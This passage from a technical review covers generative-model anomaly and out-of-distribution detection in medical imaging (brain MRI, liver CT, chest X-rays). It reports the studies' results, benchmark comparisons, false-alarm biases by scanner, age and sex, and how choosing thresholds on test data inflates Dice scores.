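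Huijben, Amirrajab and Pluim (2024) observed this trade-off directly in *Enhancing Reconstruction-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Brain MRI*. They trained autoencoders on brain slices of 256 × 256 pixels from 720 healthy people, with codes in grids from 2 × 2 to 16 × 16 and 32 numbers at each grid position (128 to 8,192 numbers in total). They then pasted a uniform circle into slices from 80 other people.

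The autoencoder with the smallest code returned something close to an average brain. The 4 × 4 version kept more of the patient's anatomy and roughly painted over the circle, but its errors elsewhere were so large that the circle didn't stand out. The 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 versions copied the circle. When the researchers trained the smallest autoencoder until it overfitted, it removed the circle and produced a sharper brain, but the anatomy differed from the patient's, so errors in healthy tissue again kept the circle from standing out.

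In a diffusion model, the amount of added noise plays the role of the code size. A little noise leaves most of the scan intact, so the model copies the lesion, while a lot of noise removes the lesion along with the details that distinguish this patient's brain from others. Roy and colleagues note that most diffusion methods set this balance by rule of thumb. The balance made a large difference in their comparison on large tumours, where the same method had both the lowest and highest Dice scores among the earlier diffusion methods. It scored 0.37 with ordinary pixel-by-pixel noise and 0.63 with simplex noise, which forms smooth blotches and so disrupts larger structures.

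### Early tests on brain lesions

Chen, Pawlowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models in the Real-World*, trained several kinds of autoencoder on MRI scans of 652 healthy people and tested them on scans of 285 patients with brain tumours and 220 who had had a stroke. The best Dice score was 0.42 for tumours and only 0.08 for strokes, even though the researchers chose the most favourable threshold for each method. A U-Net trained on outlined lesions reached 0.80 for tumours and 0.50 for strokes. The tumours were bright and often large, whereas the stroke lesions were dark and resembled normal structures.

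A much simpler method beat every autoencoder on one measure, pixel-level AUROC. It described the brightness of each tissue type with a bell curve and used a brain atlas to determine which tissues to expect at each position. It scored 80% for tumours and 78% for strokes, compared with 70% and 67% for the best autoencoders. Even subtracting an average healthy brain from each scan scored 65% for tumours, slightly above the 63% of a plain autoencoder.

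The simple method ranked pixels better across all thresholds, but its Dice score for tumours was only 0.22, so it was worse at outlining a tumour with any single threshold. It also benefited from anatomical information that the autoencoders lacked. Still, the comparison shows that much of the signal in these scans was plain brightness, which a detector can use without a deep generative model.

Chen and colleagues gave one reason for the poor results. Even when an autoencoder turns a lesion into healthy-looking tissue, the change in brightness can be smaller than the reconstruction error at a bright healthy pixel. Felix Meissen and colleagues later examined this dependence on brightness in more detail, and Huijben and colleagues cite their work as showing significant limitations of reconstruction error in greyscale images. Better reconstruction reduces errors in healthy tissue, but it can't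 make a faint lesion differ more from the tissue that should be there.

*The role of noise in denoising models for anomaly detection* (2023) argues that, in head CT, reconstruction error may suit a large haemorrhage but has difficulty with ischaemia (tissue short of blood), which changes brightness only slightly. For such subtle lesions, the paper suggests networks that learn to predict an anomaly score directly, as several successful entries in a public detection challenge did.

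### Scanner differences mistaken for disease

A healthy patient in an unfamiliar scanner can also produce a large reconstruction error. In *The OOD Blind Spot of Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, Heer, Postels and colleagues (2021) trained a VAE on scans of 653 healthy people and tested it on a tumour dataset recorded with other scanners and settings. They scored each slice by its average absolute error.

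The score distinguished tumour-free slices in the new collection from healthy slices in the original one with an AUROC of 84%. It separated slices with tumours from healthy slices of both collections with an AUROC of only 72%. The detector therefore detected the source of a scan more reliably than the presence of a tumour. However, the tumour-free slices came from patients with tumours, so subtle effects of disease may explain part of the 84%.

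Matching the brightness distribution of every scan to a reference scan hardly helped. The AUROC for detecting tumours rose from 72% to 74%, but the AUROC for distinguishing tumour-free slices from the original collection stayed at 85%. Turning the matched test scans upside down lowered the tumour-detection AUROC to 59%.

Heer and colleagues also tried to separate the two causes by the shape of the error map. A lesion should concentrate the error in one place, while a new scanner should spread it across the brain. To measure this, they divided each pixel's error by the total and computed

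H = −(1/log n) Σ r_j log r_j,

where r_j is the resulting share of pixel j and n is the number of brain pixels. H is near 1 when the error is evenly spread and near 0 when it is concentrated in a few pixels. The idea is reasonable, but H detected tumours with an AUROC of only 66% on the brightness-matched scans, compared with 74% for the plain error. One likely reason is that an autoencoder spreads error over healthy edges in every scan, whatever its origin.

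### Local and global artefacts in brain MRI

Huijben and colleagues tested whether a better measure of the difference between a scan and its reconstruction could improve anomaly detection with a simple autoencoder. They reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which is high when a detector marks most of the anomalous pixels and few others. A typical anomaly, a circle pasted into the slice, covered about 4% of the slice, so random marking would give roughly 0.04. Absolute error gave 0.26 with the 2 × 2 autoencoder and 0.15 with the 8 × 8 one.

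Two measures did better. One was LPIPS, and the other was the contrast component of SSIM, which compares how much brightness varies within small windows:

c = (2σ_x σ_x̂ + C)/(σ_x² + σ_x̂² + C).

Here σ_x and σ_x̂ are the standard deviations of brightness in the scan and the re-creation, and C is a small constant. A uniform circle has no variation inside it, so even a faint texture in the re-creation lowers c. Averaging both measures over both autoencoders raised the result to 0.66. This figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the combination using the same circles. The contrast measure is also especially suited to uniform circles, while real lesions usually have some texture.

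They then applied the combined detector, without further tuning, to ten kinds of simulated artefact. Three were local, and the results were 0.50 for circles that were mostly smaller, 0.55 for swapped patches and 0.18 for thin black stripes. Averaging over the slice nearly erased the effect of the local artefacts on the score. Healthy slices had a mean score of 0.070, compared with 0.078 for slices with circles and 0.082 for those with stripes. Each altered slice tended to score higher than its own original, but a hospital has no clean copy for comparison.

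Most of the seven global artefacts, which included blur, noise and patient movement, raised the average score more clearly. The score's rank correlation with severity was 0.96 for blur, but for movement it was only 0.24 with the amount of rotation and 0.09 with the amount of shift. Part of the success with global artefacts was accidental, because the simulations of movement, noise, ghosting (repeated faint copies of the anatomy) and spikes (stripe patterns from faulty measurements) also changed the black background, which the autoencoders then reconstructed badly. The detector may therefore have responded to the empty space around the head as much as to the artefacts in the brain itself.

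### Liver CT and the weight of the background

A network for outlining the liver had worked on normal livers but failed completely on images showing a stent or ascites (fluid in the abdomen). In 2023, Woodland and colleagues studied scans likely to cause such failures. They trained a GAN called StyleGAN2 on 3,234 liver scans from 456 patients and tested it on scans of other body parts and of livers with needles or ascites.

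Within the body, the Wasserstein distance detected the wrong body part with an AUROC of 91% to 99%. The AUROC was only 70% for needles and 66% for ascites, although the GAN could not re-create either at all. The GAN's errors on ordinary livers were too large and varied for these failures to stand out, partly because adjacent organs bright with contrast agent also produced large errors. SSIM ranked needles in the opposite direction from every other group, so no single SSIM threshold could have detected all the groups.

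*Generative Modeling for Interpretable Anomaly Detection in Medical Imaging* (Woodland, Altaie and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 3,339 scans from the same hospital and compared scores for the whole image with scores for the body alone. The table gives AUROCs.

| Unfamiliar slices | Squared error, whole image | Squared error, body only | Wasserstein, whole image | Wasserstein, body only |
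|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20% | 90% | 66% | 100% |
| Head and neck | 15% | 90% | 37% | 96% |
| Lung | 79% | 90% | 89% | 94% |
| Female pelvis | 48% | 70% | 71% | 90% |
| Liver with needles | 58% | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| Liver with ascites | 43% | 50% | 60% | 67% |

Squared error over whole images ranked brain slices as more familiar than liver slices 80% of the time. A head fills less of the image than an abdomen, and the GAN reproduced the black background almost perfectly, so the average error was low even though the GAN had reconstructed the brain as an abdomen filled with liver-like tissue, which looked nothing like the original. Excluding the background corrected the ranking, but it helped much less with the needles and ascites, which were small parts of an otherwise familiar abdomen.

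The error map was more useful for finding the anomaly than for deciding whether a slice contained one. The researchers divided slices of 512 × 512 pixels into patches and selected the patch with the largest Wasserstein distance. With patches of 128 × 128 pixels, the selected patch contained the needle, or a strong artefact caused by it, in 70% of cases and ascites in 93%. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, the figures fell to 43% and 55%. Large patches are more likely to include part of a widespread pool of fluid by chance. Every slice in this test contained an anomaly, but in practice the method would also select a patch in every normal slice.

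Woodland and colleagues therefore propose using a separate detector to flag the scan and the GAN's map to suggest why. In 2023 they had also warned that if the outlining network fails and the detector doesn't flag the scan, a clinician may take the lack of a flag as evidence that the outline is correct.

### Chest X-rays and the choice of score

The 2025 study also trained a GAN on 112,120 chest X-rays and searched for unsuitable images in a large research archive. Here squared error worked better than the Wasserstein distance for nearly every group. For edge-filtered images, the AUROC was 98% with squared error and 57% with the Wasserstein distance. The CT experiment had found the opposite order, so the best measure for one kind of scan may be a poor choice for another.

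The GAN detected added or altered content more reliably than missing content. Squared error reached an AUROC of 90% for X-rays with black and white swapped, 79% for those with the ribs removed, and 62% for images without any anatomy. Six of the 13 images without anatomy were entirely black, and the GAN re-created them well even though they were useless for diagnosis.

In *Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Shifts in Chest X-ray Imaging*, Karimi, Farnia and Bae (2025) trained a GAN on frontal chest X-rays and treated side views as unfamiliar. Their software adjusts the GAN's input until the difference between its output and the X-ray reaches a chosen level. It then applies the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of values, and flags the image if the p-value is below 0.05.

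The accuracy was 97.5% at the best of five settings and 82.5% at the worst. It ranged from 78% to 92.5% when the roles of the two views were reversed. An ordinary edge-detection algorithm, also tuned for the task, reached 83%, about the same as the GAN's 82.5%. Karimi and colleagues describe no separate set of images for choosing the setting, so 97.5% is probably higher than a hospital would see. The test that produces the p-value assumes independent values, but neighbouring pixels are strongly related, so a threshold of 0.05 doesn't guarantee that 5% of familiar X-rays will trigger a flag.

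### Comparing an error with its normal size

One remedy is to judge an error by how unusual it is in familiar scans. *MaRS* (2026) argues that the main weakness of these detectors lies in how they score the differences, not in the quality of the re-creation. It works with features of the image and uses the Mahalanobis distance,

s = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r,

where r is the difference for the new scan, measured from its average in familiar scans, and Σ is the covariance of these differences in familiar scans. Errors that are small but rare then count for more than errors that are large but common.

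In the earlier example, suppose that errors in healthy scans typically vary by 0.02 at the lesion's position and by 0.30 at the edge. If the errors are independent and their averages are negligible, the lesion contributes (0.10/0.02)² = 25 to the score and the edge contributes (0.30/0.30)² = 1. *MaRS* outperformed the methods it was compared with on three types of medical image. However, this scoring doesn't distinguish disease from a change of scanner, because a new scanner can also produce errors that are rare in the training data.

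*Deep learning-based self-supervised detection and localization of magnetic resonance imaging anomalies* (2026), a study of MRI for planning radiotherapy, handles scanner noise differently. Its software produces an ordinary reconstruction of the brain scan and a "healed" version meant to be free of anomalies, then measures LPIPS between these two images instead of between the scan and the healed version. Noise that the network can't reproduce is missing from both images, so it shouldn't affect the score. The software also compares each LPIPS value with those from normal scans.

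In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (2022), Graham, Nachev and colleagues added noise to an image at many levels, reconstructed it from each, and used all the errors together, so they didn't have to choose a single bottleneck. The score can then include a change that disappears only under strong noise, without relying on strong noise alone. One diffusion model handles every level, so no retraining is needed. *Histogram- and Diffusion-Based Medical Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) applied this approach to medical images, with separate models for the brain and the abdomen.

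The method does well on some pairs of natural image collections and fails on others. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the method averaged an AUROC of 81.7% over 12 pairs. When the familiar images were celebrity faces, it detected house numbers with an AUROC of 99.2%. Its AUROC fell to 46.2%, slightly worse than guessing, when the familiar images were CIFAR-100 photographs and the unfamiliar ones were similar photographs from CIFAR-10.

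### Unfamiliar images that are easier to re-create

Even an ideal diffusion model can re-create unfamiliar images better than familiar ones. Javid and colleagues proved this in *DUO* for a model that makes the best possible guess of the clean image. Let p be the distribution of familiar images and q that of unfamiliar ones, and let the noisy version of an image x be α_t x + β_t ε, where ε is random noise. The average squared error on unfamiliar images minus that on familiar ones is

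Δ(t) = B(t) + (β_t⁴/α_t²) E_q‖∇log p_t − ∇log q_t‖²,

where p_t and q_t are the distributions of the noisy images. The second term measures how far the two distributions differ and is never negative. B(t) compares how hard the two collections are to denoise, each with a model made for it. If the unfamiliar images are much easier, B(t) is negative and can outweigh the other term. Entropy has a similar effect on likelihood, where simple images can score well despite being unfamiliar.

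A one-number example shows how this happens. Suppose familiar values are always 0 or 10, with equal probability, and an unfamiliar value is 5. Heavy noise makes 0 and 10 indistinguishable, so the model's best estimate is close to 5. The squared error is then about 25 for familiar values and almost zero for the unfamiliar one. With little noise, the model reconstructs 0 and 10 correctly but pulls the 5 towards one of them, so the error is larger for the unfamiliar value.

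The model's uncertainty is still informative under heavy noise. A noisy value near 5 is the most ambiguous, and a small change to it shifts the best guess more than the same change would elsewhere. *EigenScore* uses this signal. For a noisy image x_t with noise level σ_t, the covariance of the possible clean images is

Cov(x | x_t) = σ_t² ∇D(x_t),

where D is the denoising network. The software changes the noisy image slightly, observes how the output changes, and estimates the few directions in which the clean image is most uncertain. It adds up the variances in those directions, known as the leading eigenvalues, and a high total suggests an unfamiliar image.

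Shoushtari and colleagues argue that the denoising error should also be higher on average for unfamiliar images. But their theorem compares two networks on the same images, and shows that a network made for those images does at least as well as one made for others. A detector needs to compare one network's errors on two collections of images, and B(t) is the term missing from the theorem for that comparison. Their own experiment also supports caution about squared error, which averaged an AUROC of 65.2% across the 12 pairs, compared with 83.4% for the leading eigenvalues.

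Uncertainty isn't always reliable either. In that experiment, the eigenvalue score reached only 44.8% when CIFAR-100 photographs were familiar and celebrity faces were not. In the main results, where the researchers tuned the method using validation data, it reached 70.0% on the same pair and averaged 86.9% overall.

*DUO* combines both kinds of evidence. It measures sensitivity inside the network, because later layers can cancel a response before it reaches the output. The software nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, records the changes in one intermediate layer, and adds up the three largest eigenvalues of their covariance. It then standardizes this sum and the reconstruction error on familiar images, and computes

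S = γ z_R + (1 − γ) z_J,

where z_R is the standardized error, z_J is the standardized sensitivity and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. The combination averaged an AUROC of 89.7% over the 12 pairs, compared with 83.8% for *EigenScore* and 81.0% for the diffusion-path score of Abdi and colleagues. It took 0.28 seconds per image, while *EigenScore* took 9.48. On the pair of CIFAR-100 photographs and faces, it still reached only 54.4%.

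Shoushtari and colleagues tested *EigenScore* only on natural images. The familiar images in the *DUO* image experiments were also natural. Microscope images appeared only as unfamiliar inputs to a model of human faces, and detecting them is far easier than finding a lesion in an otherwise normal scan. A smooth cyst may be easier to denoise than the textured tissue it displaces, so the problem that *DUO* addresses could well occur in medicine, but *DUO*'s solution is untested there.

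*DUO* chooses its intermediate layer by finding the one that best distinguishes familiar images from rotated or flipped copies of themselves. This makes sense for faces and house numbers, which have a clear top and bottom. But tissue on a microscope slide has no natural orientation, so a rotated copy is as familiar as the original, and the choice of layer would be close to arbitrary.

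## Large comparisons of detectors across scanners, diseases and patients

Most of the experiments so far tested a few detectors on one or two collections of scans, and the researchers had often designed one of the detectors. Large comparisons run many detectors on the same scans, which makes it easier to see how much a result depends on the disease, scanner, patient and threshold.

### Eight detectors on the same brain scans

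In *Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging*, Frotscher, Baumgartner and Wolfers (2025) compared eight detectors of brain lesions. They trained each one on 2,976 T1 scans and, separately, on 2,972 T2 scans (two standard types of MRI in which different tissues appear bright). The training scans were of healthy people aged 6 to 89 and came from six scanners. The test set had 2,221 T1 and 1,262 T2 scans of healthy people and of patients with tumours, strokes, multiple sclerosis or white matter hyperintensities, which are small bright spots common in older people.

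Only one of the eight, ANDi, is clearly a generative model. This diffusion model compares its predicted denoising steps with the actual ones at many noise levels. Three others also re-create the scan. RIAD and IterMask hide parts of it and predict what is missing, while Disyre learns to undo artificial lesions gradually added to healthy scans. The remaining four (FAE, UniAD, RD and PatchCore) use features from networks trained on photographs. PatchCore, for instance, stores the features of healthy patches and measures how far a new patch is from the nearest stored one.

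The table gives Dice scores at thresholds chosen on separate validation scans.

| Detector | Tumours (T2) | Strokes, familiar scanners (T1) | Strokes, new scanners (T1) | Multiple sclerosis (T2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disyre | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| ANDi | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| IterMask | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| RIAD | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| FAE | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
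| UniAD | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| PatchCore | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| RD | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

Frotscher and colleagues give the range of Dice scores as about 0.03 to 0.65, although a few scores at validation thresholds were as low as 0.015. Disyre did best overall, followed by ANDi, but no detector was best in every test. On T1 scans of tumours, for example, FAE scored 0.44 and Disyre 0.26. All the detectors did worse on small lesions and on lesions with little contrast. ANDi was Frotscher's own method, which is a reason for caution about its second place, but the team invited the designers of the other methods to check their code.

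The feature-based detectors were more robust to a change of scanner. Among patients with the largest strokes, the scores of ANDi, Disyre and IterMask fell significantly on scanners absent from the training set, while those of the four feature-based detectors did not. This robustness is of limited value because the feature-based detectors' scores were already low on familiar scanners. Disyre's score on new scanners was still more than twice that of any feature-based detector on familiar ones.

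### False alarms by scanner, age and sex

The researchers then applied the same thresholds to scans of healthy people and measured the share of normal voxels that each detector marked. On T1 scans resembling the training data, PatchCore marked 0.03% of normal voxels. On scans from older 1.5-tesla machines, it marked 1.8%, nearly sixty times as many. IterMask's share rose from 1.7% to 16%. Disyre stayed at or below 0.2% in all three healthy groups. A hospital that adopts a threshold from a published study could therefore see far more false alarms than the study reported, even if its patients are just as healthy.

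In a separate collection of 725 healthy adults, every detector also marked more tissue as abnormal in older people than in younger ones. Frotscher and colleagues attribute this to normal changes in the ageing brain. The analysis treated every voxel in these scans as healthy, so some of the marks may also be real abnormalities that nobody had outlined.

All eight detectors produced more false positives in men than in women. On T1 scans, FAE wrongly flagged an average of 1.05% of normal voxels in men and 0.60% in women. The gap was smaller for Disyre, which flagged 0.14% in men and 0.10% in women. The detectors that found lesions best tended to be less biased, so accuracy and fairness didn't conflict here. The study tested age and sex separately and had no data on ethnicity or other illnesses.

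One proposed remedy is to set a separate threshold for each scanner or age group. This would even out the false alarms, but a higher threshold for older people would also miss some of their real lesions. Among tumour patients, age made no significant difference to the Dice score for seven of the eight detectors, so there is no sign that older patients' extra false alarms currently come with better detection.

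When the researchers cut the training set to 92 scans, about 3% of its size, Dice scores on the validation scans hardly changed for any detector except UniAD. They left RIAD out of this test because its training was unstable, and PatchCore had already used only 92 scans. The small set was a sample of the large one, so the result shows that more scans of the same kind add little, but not whether scans from other scanners or age groups would help.

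### Why a threshold chosen on the test set inflates results

In many studies, researchers choose the threshold that gives the highest Dice score on the test scans, which tends to inflate the score they report. Suppose two thresholds would both average 0.30 in the long run, but on one test set the first happens to score 0.28 and the second 0.33. A researcher who chooses the second would report 0.33, although the next hospital to use it should expect 0.30.

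Tuning the threshold on the test set gives a detector a second advantage that doesn't depend on chance. A test set usually contains a single disease, so the threshold adapts to lesions of a certain size and brightness. In a hospital, this would amount to knowing the diagnosis before running the detector.

Frotscher and colleagues reported scores with both kinds of threshold, and the difference depended on the lesions. For tumours on T2 scans, Disyre scored 0.646 with the test-set threshold and 0.645 with the validation threshold. For multiple sclerosis on T2 scans, PatchCore fell from 0.058 to 0.015, so about three quarters of its already tiny score came from setting the threshold on the test set.

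Even the validation thresholds somewhat favored the methods, because the 92 validation scans came from the same patient collections as the test scans and included every disease in the test. The researchers also used these validation scans to adjust each method's settings and to decide which stage of training to keep.

### How evaluation choices change the winner

The threshold is one of many choices in an evaluation. *MIRTO* (Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee, 2026) evaluated the finished anomaly maps of four detectors for 312 tumour patients in 15,552 defensible ways. It varied the performance measure, the rule for setting the threshold, the volume of false positives allowed and the definition of a lesion, among other choices. Three of the detectors were generative: two diffusion models (UCCD and cDDPM) and REFLECT, which moves a compressed scan towards a healthy version in one step. The fourth,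 AnomalyDINO, instead compares features from a pretrained network.

The detectors ranked in the same order by voxel-level AUROC in every evaluation, with REFLECT first and AnomalyDINO last. The leader by Dice score varied, with each of the three generative detectors coming first in between 26% and 39% of the evaluations. For example, REFLECT averaged 0.24 and UCCD 0.44 with a strict threshold meant to allow 5 cm³ of false positives per patient. Both averaged 0.55 with 40 cm³ allowed, but REFLECT led by 0.06 when the researchers pooled all patients' voxels before calculating the score. Pooling gives more weight to patients with large tumours, and REFLECT did well on those patients.

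The share of lesions found depended even more on definitions. The choice of detector explained only 14% of the variation in this measure, compared with 95% for voxel-level AUROC. The tumour outlines contained 5,473 separate pieces, but only 472 were at least 50 mm³, and no detector found any of the smaller ones. A detector that found 236 pieces would have a sensitivity of 50% if the smaller pieces don't count and 4% if they do.

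Removing a true finding can also raise the Dice score. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee show that deleting a marked region raises the score whenever the share of real lesion in that region is below half the current score. At a score of 0.5 the threshold is 25%, so deleting a region that is 20% lesion raises the score, even if that region was the only mark on a second, smaller tumour.

At one point, their software mistakenly read cDDPM's maps with the axes in the wrong order and ignored how the maps had been cropped. This lowered voxel-level AUROC from 87.3% to 58.3%, but a slice-level measure, which only tests whether the slices containing a tumour are identified, fell by about 11 points. When they deliberately flipped AnomalyDINO's maps from front to back, its slice-level AUROC rose by 18 points. A plausible slice-level result is therefore weak evidence that a detector is highlighting the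 right place.

Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee also tested the hypothesis that setting the threshold on test scans inflates Dice by at least 0.02 at a false-positive allowance of 20 cm³. The hypothesis narrowly failed. For REFLECT and cDDPM, the gain was 0.02 to 0.07 at allowances of 5 to 20 cm³, but for UCCD it was close to zero and once slightly negative. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because they chose the test-set threshold to produce the allowed volume of false positives, not to maximize Dice. A threshold that maximizes Dice on the test set can't score lower there than any other threshold.

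When thresholds set on validation data for a nominal 20 cm³ of false positives were applied to new patients, UCCD produced 18.9 cm³ per patient and cDDPM produced 12.9 cm³. UCCD's Dice score was significantly higher, by 0.020, but the difference disappeared when both detectors produced the same volume of false positives.

An average is also a poor guide to any single patient. At the same setting, the median patient had between 3 and 10 cm³ of false positives, depending on the detector, and the worst had between 210 and 604 cm³. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that sets the threshold so that on average no more than 10% of new patients exceed 20 cm³. It met this target on the test patients but lowered Dice by 0.05 to 0.12. However, the calibration set had only 24 patients, and roughly three in ten sets of that size would give a threshold that misses the target.

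These results all come from tumours on one type of MRI, and the researchers developed their protocol on the same 312 patients, so they call their tests exploratory. Even so, the reversals are large enough to cast doubt on any ranking that depends on a single Dice score.

### Eight years of published results

*Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (Mahé, Bannier and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 33 studies published since 2018. Nine used autoencoders, nine VAEs, four GANs and eleven diffusion models. Dice scores varied widely, and the highest tumour and stroke scores came from thresholds chosen on the test set.

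| Lesions | Threshold set without the test scans | Highest score with a test-set threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours | 0.30–0.77 | 0.85 |
| Strokes | 0.15–0.33 | 0.42 |
| Multiple sclerosis | 0.06–0.61 | 0.38 |

Of the 28 studies that reported Dice scores, ten had chosen the threshold on the test set, and this became more common after 2022. Eighteen of the 33 studies used data from a single centre in at least one evaluation. Eleven took their healthy training scans from the same collection as the diseased test scans, which avoids the problem of a new scanner. The reviewers found no consistent improvement from autoencoders to diffusion models, but the studies differ in too many ways to show that the type of model makes no difference.

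The review also shows that a detector can have a high AUROC and still outline lesions poorly. One autoencoder reached a pixel-level AUROC of 88.6% for multiple sclerosis, but its Dice score was 0.17 even with the best threshold. This happens because lesions take up so little of a scan. If 1,000 of a million voxels belong to lesions, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly marks 5% of the rest will mark almost 51,000 voxels, of which only 800 belong to lesions, giving a Dice score of 0.03.

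Detectors score low on small lesions partly because the same outlining error lowers the Dice score more when the lesion is small. If a detector draws the edge of a round lesion 1 mm too far out, the Dice score is 0.93 for a lesion with a radius of 20 mm but 0.59 for one with a radius of 3 mm. None of the 33 studies counted how many individual lesions a detector found, so the low scores could mean that detectors miss small lesions or that they find them but outline them badly. The difference matters for a tool meant to draw a radiologist's attention.

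### Diseased scans in a healthy training set

The detectors in the review learn from scans labelled as healthy. In *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in 3D Brain MRI using Deep Learning*, Behrendt, Bengs and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when a few of those labels are wrong. They trained an autoencoder on 600 healthy brain scans plus different numbers of tumour scans, then measured how well reconstruction error distinguished 160 other tumour patients from 320 healthy people.

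| Share of tumour scans in training | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None | 93.5% |
| About 3% | 88.9% |
| About 6% | 83.5% |
| About 12% | 80.4% |

The more tumour scans the training set contained, the more the autoencoder learned to copy tumours, and the harm was noticeable when they made up 3% of the set. In Frotscher's comparison, discarding 97% of the correct training scans made little difference to most of the detectors. The two studies used different models and measures, but together they suggest that effort is better spent checking a training set than enlarging it.

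The experiment may overstate the effect of ordinary labelling errors. The added tumour scans came from the same collection as the test's tumour scans, so the autoencoder could also have learned the effects of that collection's scanners and image processing. Radiologists are also more likely to overlook a faint lesion than a large tumour.

Behrendt and colleagues tried to repair the training set automatically by removing scans with unusually large reconstruction errors every five rounds of training. This improved detection, most clearly at 6% and 12%. But the method removed more healthy scans than diseased ones, and some of the rejected scans simply showed unusual-looking brains. A detector trained on the remaining scans could be more likely to flag healthy people with uncommon anatomy.

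### Whole scans and a brightness histogram

The comparisons above test whether detectors can locate a lesion. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) tested whether detectors can recognise a whole scan as unfamiliar to a network that outlines disease. They used one network that outlines lung nodules on chest CT and another that outlines a benign tumour of the hearing and balance nerve on brain MRI. Their 13 tests covered other body parts, other diseases, new scanners and simulated faults.

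The comparison covered six published methods, none of them generative. It excluded methods based on reconstruction error because these had performed much worse in a public challenge. Four of the six measure the outlining network's uncertainty. The other two, SVD and MOOD-1, suit three-dimensional outlining better. SVD compares a scan's internal network features with those of the nearest training scan, and MOOD-1 is a network trained to find artificial anomalies.

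The lowest average false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate was 0.59 among the general methods and 0.31 among the two specialized ones, achieved by SVD. In this paper, as in Gutbrod and colleagues' work, a true positive is a familiar scan that the detector accepts. A rate of 0.31 therefore means that SVD misses an average of 31% of unfamiliar scans when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

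One result confirms this reading. The network correctly outlined nothing in about 85% of healthy brains, and one uncertainty method automatically gives scans with no outline the most familiar score possible. The paper reports a rate of 0.85 for that method on healthy brains, which makes sense only if the rate is the share of unfamiliar scans missed.

The convention makes a large difference. In the earlier example of 10,000 scans, of which 100 are unfamiliar, a rate of 0.31 gives 69 correct flags and 495 false alarms, so about one flag in eight is correct. If 0.31 were instead the share of familiar scans flagged at 95% sensitivity, there would be 95 correct flags and about 3,070 false alarms, or about one correct flag in 33. Both calculations assume that the average over 13 test sets applies to a hospital's own mix of unfamiliar scans.

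Vasiliuk and colleagues then beat all six methods with one that needs no neural network. Their software converts every scan to the same voxel size and brightness range, counts the voxels in each brightness band, and reduces this histogram to fewer numbers with principal component analysis. The score is the distance to the nearest histogram in the training set. The method ignores where anything is in the scan, yet its average rate was 0.25. The table shows the share of unfamiliar scans missed when each method flags 5% of familiar ones.

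| Unfamiliar scans | Histogram | SVD | MOOD-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head CT | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Liver CT | 51% | 13% | 56% |
| Chest CT with COVID-19 | 54% | 75% | 51% |
| Chest CT, new scanners | 88% | 89% | 73% |
| Brain MRI with another type of tumour | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Brain MRI, new scanners | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Brain MRI, simulated movement | 0% | 58% | 73% |

A histogram doesn't record a tumour's shape or position, so it probably separated the two tumour collections by overall differences in brightness. Brightness has a fixed physical scale in CT but not in MRI, which may be why the histogram did so much better on MRI.

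How often the methods flagged scans had little to do with how much those scans harmed the outlining network's accuracy. Scans from the new MRI scanners, which the histogram and SVD methods detected perfectly, lowered the network's Dice score only from 0.92 to 0.89. Scans from the new CT scanners lowered it from 0.50 to 0.18, yet every method missed at least 73% of them. Differences in how experts had marked the nodules may explain part of the drop on CT, but a hospital would still want a warning about the CT scans far more than about the MRI scans.

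### A challenge with hidden test scans

The Medical Out-of-Distribution Analysis Challenge (MOOD) is the public challenge that led Vasiliuk and colleagues to leave out reconstruction error. Entrants train their software on healthy brain MRI and abdominal CT scans, then submit it to the organisers, who run it on hidden test scans so that entrants cannot choose a threshold on the test set. Real scans with every possible anomaly are hard to collect, so the organisers insert artificial anomalies into healthy scans.

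The winning entry in 2021 created artificial anomalies by cutting a patch from one place and pasting it into another, then trained a network to outline them. The best entry of 2022 refined this approach and averaged five networks. An early version of the brightness histogram came second that year, ahead of many neural networks.

Success in the challenge may not carry over to real disease. Mahé and colleagues warn that artificial anomalies can inflate results, and tests of MOOD-1, which reproduces the winning approach, support this. MOOD-1 missed only 11% of chest CT scans with an artificially damaged patch, which resembled the anomalies it was trained on, but 88% of brain scans with a simulated fault in the raw MRI data. However, Disyre was also trained on artificial lesions, and it did best on real tumours and strokes in Frotscher's comparison. Training on artificial anomalies can therefore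 work for real lesions, but testing on the same kind of anomaly can't show how well.

### Perfect scores and subtle cases

*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* compares a classifier that uses 39 simple measurements with ResNet-18, a standard deep network. Neither is generative. Both picked out retinal photographs with an AUROC of 100%. On images shrunk to an eighth of their size, the simple classifier was right 99.9% of the time in the external test, and ResNet-18 was right 99.7% of the time at its lowest resolution. Two of the external test's four sources also appear in the list of training data, so the test was not entirely new to either classifier.

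The simple classifier took 31 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor, and the deep network took 183. Loading the network and the image accounted for 173 of those 183 milliseconds, so a hospital system that keeps the network in memory would remove most of the difference.

These perfect scores are compatible with the weak results on strokes and multiple sclerosis because the tasks have little in common. A detector can recognise a retinal photograph by its overall shape and colour, whereas a small lesion changes only a few hundred voxels in a brain that already differs from other healthy brains in thousands of places. The same histogram method caught every head CT but missed 88% of chest scans from new scanners.

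A hospital could therefore use a cheap filter for the wrong body part or type of image and judge detectors of subtle disease separately.

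## Experiments that give reconstruction models unfamiliar scans

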